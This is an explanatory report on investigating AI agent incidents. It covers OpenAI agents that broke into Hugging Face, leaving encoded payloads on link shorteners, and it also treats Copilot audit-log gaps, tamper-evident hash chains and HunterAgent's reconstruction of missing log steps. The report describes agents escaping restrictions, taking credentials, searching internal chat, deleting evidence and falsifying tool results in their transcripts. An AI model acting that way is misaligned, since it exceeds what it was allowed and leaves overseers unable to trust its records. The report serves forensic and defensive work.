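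| C | `Jyk=` | `')` | None |

The fragments are in base64, which writes any data with letters, digits and a few symbols. They can be joined in order and decoded to give `print('hello')`, an instruction to display the word "hello". Base64 hides the text from a casual reader, but it has no key, so anyone who recognises it can decode it.

Collecting links in bulk can recover more than following them from a known start. If link B had disappeared, a program that began at A would stop after one fragment, but an investigator with the whole collection would still have C and could see that something before it was missing. The collection would also include chains whose starting points the investigator didn't know.

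Most of the difficulty was in decoding the payloads. The agents used hundreds of formats, and some payloads had several layers of encoding and compression, which a program has to remove in the right order. Some of these payloads also contained encrypted blocks. The team could find the keys only in other chains, so decoding one payload sometimes made another readable. The encrypted blocks carried digital signatures, which could help an investigator group payloads by signer, but identifying the agent behind a signature would require a record of who held each key.

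The agents created almost a million links, or about twelve for each decoded payload. The chain that started the investigation also had a dozen links. The comparison is rough because some links hold material the team hasn't decoded.

Payloads and actions are different units, so the gap between the 80,000 payloads and the 17,613 actions that Hugging Face recovered does not show that the company missed most of the attack. Several agents may have packed up the same script, and one agent may have prepared five versions and run only the last. Some payloads may have been messages or stolen data, with no instructions to run.

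*Precise Records, Unstable Meanings* (Bosch, 2026) shows that a count of records can differ greatly from a count of events. It audits twelve weeks of records from one deployment of coding agents, including a "claims ledger" with 28,055 rows. The software had generated 27,938 of these automatically when it retrieved information. The other 117 were a mixture that didn't establish that any task had been completed or any result was correct.

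### Hugging Face's confirmation

The team told Hugging Face about the links on 21 September. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched artefacts from its own investigation and called them "duplicates". It had already known that the agents used link shorteners, but it had not known about this list of links.

The match largely rules out a hoax. Some payloads contained Hugging Face access keys, and the company confirmed that it had revoked them. Whoever made those links must therefore have had real keys, which an outsider could not have guessed.

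Rebuilding the attack from public links also strengthens Hugging Face's own reconstruction, much of which came from sandbox logs that the agents could have altered. The link shortener held separate copies of the same payloads. If an agent had later rewritten a script in the sandbox logs, the two copies would probably have differed. Comparing them couldn't expose a script that was misleading from the start, because the agents wrote both copies.

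How much the match shows also depends on how many payloads Hugging Face compared and where it got its own copies. A script found on one of its production machines had reached its target, but if a script appeared only in the sandbox's logs, the agents may have prepared it there and never sent it further. If Hugging Face checked only a sample, the only evidence for the rest of the 80,000 is their resemblance to that sample.

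If Hugging Face knew about the payloads but hadn't published them, that would explain both the word "duplicates" and why Swarm traces describes many of the agents' behaviours as previously unknown. In that case, the public learned far more from the investigation than the company did. Hugging Face did learn that copies of the material were still online, and it couldn't have had them all removed without a list of where they were.

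### Written, run and successful

A recovered payload is good evidence that someone wrote it, but not that anyone ran it or that it worked. In the invented chain above, the fragments prove that `print('hello')` existed, but they don't show that "hello" ever appeared on a screen. Swarm traces is fairly careful about this distinction. It describes the payloads as scripts that agents "tried to run", and reports that agents tried to delete evidence and build programs for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

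| Finding in Swarm traces | What the claim requires | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent called credentials and server resources "LOOT" | Someone wrote the word | The payload itself |
| A script scanned Hugging Face's internal network | The script ran | Its output, or matching connections in the company's network logs |
| Agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, its internal chat | The search ran and returned messages | Messages that the company recognises, or Slack's access records |

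The "LOOT" finding needs the least support because it is only about the text. The label doesn't show that the agent thought of itself as a thief, since security testers commonly use "loot" for whatever they collect from a system, and an agent could have picked up the word from their manuals and software.

The network script was the first payload the team decoded. An investigator can learn from its code which addresses it was meant to check and what it would have done with the responses, but establishing that it ran requires something only a run could have produced. A list of machines that existed on the internal network would be good evidence, although the agent could have copied the list from a document.

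Swarm traces states that agents "accessed and searched" Slack for information about their evaluation. Even proof that a payload ran wouldn't be enough to support this claim, because Slack might have rejected the request. A payload containing only the search request therefore couldn't support it, but one containing real messages from Hugging Face's staff would, because the agents must have got them from somewhere.

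Swarm traces says in its introduction that agents "attempted to query" outside language models through Hugging Face, but the heading of the detailed finding says they interacted with those models. A request alone would show only an attempt, so the heading's wording needs further evidence, such as a model's reply in a later payload.

If a payload contains an access key that Hugging Face recognises, an agent had obtained that key before it made the payload. This doesn't establish how the agent got the key, since the agents were already sharing working credentials before they entered the company's production systems. Only the company's login records could show whether the agent used it.

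Claims about an agent's state of mind are even harder to verify. Swarm traces reports that agents ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data they had taken was sensitive. A payload could show that an agent handled data that included a warning. But the agent ignored the warning only if its model received it in context and continued anyway, and a chain of links doesn't record the context. OpenAI's transcripts would be a much better place to check.

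Dubach similarly recommends describing the attack's consequences in separate sentences for access, modification and publication, so that readers don't confuse permission to change source code with a change to the released software. Dubach also labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. By that standard, the word "LOOT" is confirmed, while any account of what the agent meant by it is at best assessed.

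Other public evidence can reveal more than the links. The security company HiddenLayer had earlier reconstructed part of the attack from public repositories, where it retrieved 510 of 544 objects. These included command output and upload times. Output is normally good evidence that a command ran, but it isn't conclusive here because some of these agents had falsified tool results in their own transcripts.

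HiddenLayer studied the code without running it. If an old payload failed today, it could still have worked in July, because Hugging Face has since revoked the keys and fixed the weaknesses. Outsiders can't restore the system as it was to test it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both confirm the attack as a whole, but it is uncertain which of the 80,000 payloads contributed to it.

### Attackers with their own servers

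The public links give an incomplete record of the Hugging Face attack. They include material that nobody has decoded, and any step the agents took by another route might have left no link. Only OpenAI's transcripts showed how many agents had joined and what they wrote about their reasons. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes the activity of OpenAI's agents in 2026 as "fully traceable through public records", which is too strong for this attack.

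Fetterman's explanation of why there was so much to find is more persuasive. The agents worked under tight restrictions and had to improvise with public services, which kept copies of what they left. Criminals who use agents can set up their own servers, and Fetterman reports that attackers are already doing this with purpose-built software such as ARTEX. An outsider then has no public shortener to search, and investigators may have to seize the server or rely on the victim's logs.

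Fetterman expects such agents to keep storing their results, working in bursts with pauses while the model reasons, and labelling their work in ways that reveal how they divided it up. A victim might see the bursts in its own logs and the labels in any scripts left on its machines. These signs would help it recognise a group of agents, but they wouldn't provide anything like 80,000 payloads.

Restricted agents have continued to leave public traces, however. Eicher and colleagues found the fleet they studied through traces on a URL scanner between 28 September and 8 October. The agents were looking up places on the Chinese map service Amap. Eicher and colleagues could also establish, to some extent, whether the agents succeeded. Some runs returned the answer the agents were looking for, but most attempts failed.

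### Publishing what the agents left behind

The links contained Hugging Face's access keys and details of its internal systems, and they had been public for more than two months when Swarm traces appeared. The company had revoked the keys in July, so anyone who found one in August couldn't have used it. But rearranging internal systems takes much longer than replacing a key, so an accurate description of them could help another attacker even after the original weaknesses are fixed.

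Before releasing the payloads, the team removed all credentials, personal information and specific details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. It also removed usernames and repository names at the company's request. The team withheld the names of the link shorteners and every block of data it hadn't decoded.

Withholding the undecoded blocks was sensible, because the team couldn't know what was in them. The keys to some encrypted blocks were in other chains, so a reader with the full collection might have opened a block that the team had failed to open and found a password or somebody's private data. Naming the shorteners would also have been risky, because readers could have gone to the original links and recovered everything the team had removed.

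These precautions make the findings harder to check. Without the shortener's name, nobody else can repeat the collection to see whether the team missed links or joined some of them wrongly. As with Chronicle's redaction, readers can match a key across payloads only if it has the same label each time. The team could let a few outside researchers examine the unredacted collection under an agreement not to publish its secrets.

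Hugging Face had four days between hearing about the links and the publication of the report, and OpenAI had one. Researchers who find a software flaw often give the developer 90 days to fix it. A shorter period is easier to defend here because the keys no longer worked and the links were already public. Still, four days gave Hugging Face little time to review more than 80,000 payloads for details the team might not have recognised as sensitive. The team called its dataset preliminary, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

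## Microsoft 365 Copilot: missing and altered records

Swarm traces could add to the account of the Hugging Face attack because the agents had left copies of their work in public. Investigators have much less to work with if no system recorded an event. In August 2025, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot learned that their logs might have such gaps. Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can find and summarise a company's files for any employee who has permission to read them. Microsoft's audit log is supposed to list the files Copilot used.

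### The audit gap

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was trying to generate audit entries to test a product when he noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without the file appearing in the audit log. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that he could reproduce this with any file and that it could also happen by chance. He reported it to Microsoft at once.

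Microsoft began reproducing the fault on 7 July, and by 10 July Korman saw that Copilot's behaviour had changed. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August and let him publish from the next day. It rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical" and didn't give it a CVE number, the public identifier that companies use to track security flaws. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers. heise's *AI assistant* points out that Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for cloud flaws, but only critical ones, even if customers didn't need to do anything.

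The gap was probably at least a year old by then. Michael Bargury of the company Zenity had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Korman describes the log as empty after such a request. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) instead describes an entry without the file's name, which is probably more accurate, since heise also mentions an empty entry. An investigator could still learn from such an entry which employee had used Copilot and when. But they couldn't tell that a file name was missing, because many harmless requests don't involve a file. Office 365 for IT Pros had tested the fix by 22 August and found that the log listed the files.

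OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the gap as an AI incident with no direct harm reported. The lack of reported harm is only mildly reassuring, because a company would normally check this log for signs of harm.

Replay can't recover an event that nobody recorded. Playing back the old log shows the same incomplete entry. An investigator could send the old request to Copilot again. If Copilot opens the salary file, that shows the request can have this effect, but it doesn't establish that Copilot opened the file in June 2025, when the files, permissions and model may all have been different.

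Other records could help a little. Microsoft stores compliance copies of Copilot conversations in users' mailboxes, and Office 365 for IT Pros could decode the full response from them. If a response from June 2025 quotes salaries that appear in only one file, Copilot probably read that file. Ordinary file access logs don't provide a second entry to compare, because Microsoft creates one when a person opens a file directly but, by design, records Copilot's access only in Copilot's own entry.

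### Testing a log for missing events

Less than two weeks after Microsoft fixed this gap, the security company Datadog found another. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, wasn't logging four kinds of administrative change, including changes to an agent's sign-in settings and to the logging of its conversations. Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025 and confirmed in October that Microsoft had fixed all four.

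In November, two of the four were missing again, though one later reappeared some of the time. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it told Datadog that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

Datadog found these gaps by making known changes, waiting 24 hours to allow for logging delays, and then looking for the entries. Any company can test its own agents this way, and should do so regularly, since a log that passed in October failed in November. The test should also check that records reach the company's monitoring software, because SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot records can be lost on the way there without warning if the company hasn't subscribed to the right feed.

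Datadog suggests using sign-in records and the events Copilot Studio still logged, such as agent creation, to find out who was working with the tool during the weeks when these four kinds of change went unlogged. This can shorten a list of suspects, but it won't show which of them made an unlogged change.

### Hash-chained logs

Even a complete log is of little use if someone can edit it unnoticed. One protection is a hash chain, in which the software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the previous hash:

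```
h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)
```

Here e_i is the ith entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The table applies this to the bookkeeping fraud, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. In the last column, someone has changed the account number in entry 2 from 2207 to 8841.

| Entry | Text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
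|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the supplier's email | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent requests a payment to the account ending 2207 | b94a | 5d03 |
| 3 | The payment service reports "accepted" | 20f6 | e871 |

The text of entry 3 is unchanged, but its hash is different because h_3 depends on h_2. In a longer log, every hash after the edit would change too. An investigator checks the log by recomputing the hashes from the text and comparing them with the stored ones. If the editor changed only the text, the first mismatch is at entry 2.

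A more careful editor would also replace the stored hashes, and the altered log would pass the check. To catch this, the company needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the editor can't reach, perhaps with an outside auditor. The auditor's copy is 20f6 but the last hash in the altered log is e871, so the log has changed.

The company also needs the outside copy to detect deletions from the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, and only the auditor's hash shows that a third existed. If the company sends out its latest hash every ten minutes, it could still lose up to ten minutes of entries without being able to tell.

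A hash chain would not have helped Copilot's customers, because it can't detect an entry that was false when written or an event that was never logged. If the payment tool reports "accepted" for a payment that the bank refused, the entry's hash is still valid. The same would be true of the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified in their transcripts. If an event never reaches the log, the software links the next entry to the last one it wrote, so the chain shows no gap.

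### Who holds the record

A company should keep the software that records an agent out of the agent's reach, much as ReVirt kept its log beneath the operating system. One way is to send the agent's model and tool calls through a separate machine, which records them in a store that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The agent has no credentials for that machine or the store. An attacker can still make the agent send misleading requests, but can't alter the record of earlier ones. The recorder will miss anything sent by another route, so the company has to close those routes or log them separately.

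Employees couldn't edit Copilot's audit log either, but it still had a gap. Keeping a log separate from the people using the system protects it from tampering, but events can still go unrecorded.

Several organisations usually hold a part of the record:

| Holder | What its copy can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, which runs the agent | The context it sent, the model's output, the tool calls and their results | Anything the model provider added on its own servers |
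| The model provider | The requests it received, the output and the exact model version | What the tools actually did |
| The tool provider, such as a bank | The request, the account that made it and its effect | What the agent had read |

Copies of a record are most useful when different organisations hold them, because a forger would have to alter the copy at each one. Copilot's customers have fewer independent records to compare, since Microsoft runs the assistant, the file store and the audit log.

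The copies also expire. Microsoft keeps audit records of employees' use of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only for customers who have turned on pay-as-you-go billing. If this rule applied to the bookkeeping agent, its records from 3 March would expire on 30 August and would be gone if a supplier complained in September. Files on the agent's own machine can disappear sooner, as OpenClaw's runtime logs do after a day. An investigator should therefore ask every holder to preserve its copy before analysing any of them. Records need to be kept longer for investigating memory poisoning, because the attacker may have planted the false note many months before it does harm.

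### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law will require logs from some AI systems, but the duties don't apply yet. The EU AI Act's main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have the same six-month minimum, as Flux Point Studios notes in a guide to the Act.

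The European Union postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Some online copies of the Act still show the old date, 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

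The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit among high-risk uses. That category probably covers an agent that rejects job applicants but not one that pays invoices.

Even a covered company may not have to keep anything close to a full trace. Article 12 requires logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, at a level of detail that suits the system's purpose. It specifies the contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Technical standards may eventually add detail for other systems, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that most are still in development.

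The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the EU's own AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to keep data. This could stop a company from deleting traces during an investigation, but it couldn't restore traces that had already expired.

### Privacy and redaction

A full trace contains whatever the agent read, which may include salaries, medical letters and working passwords, so there are good reasons not to record everything. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting the text of Copilot chats in a log that administrators can read would be a major privacy violation. Such a log would also give an attacker who took over an administrator's account a large store of company secrets.

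Microsoft's audit records contain an identifier for each prompt and response, but not the text of either. The records can show which files Copilot read, which model it used and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in one of the files. To find out what the employee asked for, an investigator has to get the conversation from another source.

Even a list of file names in Copilot's records can create legal trouble. Office 365 for IT Pros discusses a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if Copilot briefly opened a file while looking for an answer, the other side in a lawsuit might demand that file as potentially relevant.

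Redaction reduces these risks but can make a later replay fail, even if the company always replaces the fraudulent account number with the same label, such as `ACCOUNT_1`. If the bookkeeping software checks the length of account numbers, it will reject the label and stop before the payment, although the original run went through. A made-up number in the correct format would avoid this problem.

Using a made-up phone number might not solve the problem for a replay that calls a live model. The real number might have begun with a foreign country code that should have made the agent suspicious, while the made-up one looks domestic. The investigator would then be measuring how the agent responds to a slightly different email. Removing names, job titles or the tone of a message could change the result even more.

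A company can avoid some of this by encrypting the full trace and giving the key to someone outside the team that runs the agent. That person releases the key only after an incident, so the investigator gets the original text and nobody can browse it in the meantime. The company still has to protect the key and delete the traces when the retention period ends.

Removing a customer's data from an old entry breaks a hash chain, just as an attacker's edit would. The usual solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the log, so the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. The company should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short item, such as an account number, and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

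### HunterAgent and inferred steps

When part of a log is missing, an investigator may still be able to work out what probably happened. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for attacks on ordinary computers after an intruder has wiped some of the logs. The system starts with two recorded events, such as an alert and a later connection to an outside server, and searches for the steps between them.

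A language model proposes the steps, using the surviving events near the last known step and eight fragments of documented attacks that resemble those events, all supplied by the software. The model might propose that a program opened a network connection, but it can't supply a process number or any other identifier that would make the proposal look like a real record.

A program with fixed rules then checks each suggested step. It rejects steps that are malformed, such as one with a port number that doesn't exist, and steps that would happen before their cause. It then looks for a matching event in a surviving log from a different source. If the network equipment recorded a connection between the same addresses and ports at about the same time, the step counts as verified.

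If the checker finds no match, the step stays in the chain as a guess, but at a cost. The cost is higher if the step is unlike any documented attack or comes after an unusually long delay. The system keeps a chain only while

```
C ≤ B · (1 + λL)
```

where C is the total cost of the unverified steps, L is the number of them, B is a budget and λ is 0.25. On one of the test datasets, B was 3.9, so a chain with two unverified steps could cost up to 5.85. Two guesses costing 2.5 and 3.0 would be acceptable. A third costing 2.0 would bring the total to 7.5, above the new limit of about 6.8, and the system would drop the chain. If it has no other chain to pursue, it stops and reports insufficient evidence. Zhao and colleagues set the budget by removing harmless events from complete logs and measuring what it cost the system to put them back.

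HunterAgent was tested on three public datasets and on 40 attacks that testers staged on their own network, with 30% of the log data suppressed. On the staged attacks, it found 83% of the real steps, and 91% of the steps it reported were right. An ordinary agent with the same model and equivalent search tools found 78% of the real steps, but only 46% of the steps it reported were right. Physically impossible steps appeared in 61.5% of the ordinary agent's chains and 6.4% of HunterAgent's, so HunterAgent's checker still misses some.

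Both the model and the checker improved HunterAgent's results. Without the model, HunterAgent found only 49% of the real steps. When the model reviewed its own suggestions, instead of the checker testing them against surviving logs, the share of impossible chains rose to 28.6%. These tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes unaided, so HunterAgent's lead may now be smaller.

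The system became much less useful as more of the log disappeared. These results are from the public OpTC dataset:

| Log data missing | Reported steps that were right | Real steps found | Searches that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 88.4% | 2.9% |
| 30% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| 70% | 84.0% | 27.3% | 95.7% |

When 70% of the records were missing, HunterAgent usually gave up, which is much better than inventing a complete account of the incident. About one in six of the steps it did report was still wrong.

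HunterAgent returns its verified and inferred steps in separate layers. It marks each inferred step as an investigative lead, with its cost and the documented attack it most resembles. Zhao and colleagues call the verified layer "court-admissible physical evidence", which is too strong because a match shows only that another log contains a fitting record, and that record may be false. When they added forged network records to the OpTC test with 30% of records missing, the share of correct steps fell from 90.4% to 81.7%.

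The separate label for inferred steps would be just as important in an agent's trace. Suppose three entries are missing between the fraudulent email and the payment. A model might fill the gap with a lookup of the supplier's bank details, because bookkeeping agents usually do one. If the investigator lists this lookup among the recorded steps, the company may conclude that its supplier register was wrong and spend weeks correcting it, when the agent never checked the register. A later analyst might even cite the lookup as evidence that the agent normally follows procedure, although it was inferred only by assuming that the agent does.

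AgentDFIR's labels of "reported", "observed" and "corroborated" don't cover a step like this, so an investigator would need to add "inferred". The label should stay with the step in any replay. An investigator could insert the supposed lookup with a plausible result to get the agent's software past the gap, and the replay might then continue to the payment even if the lookup never took place.
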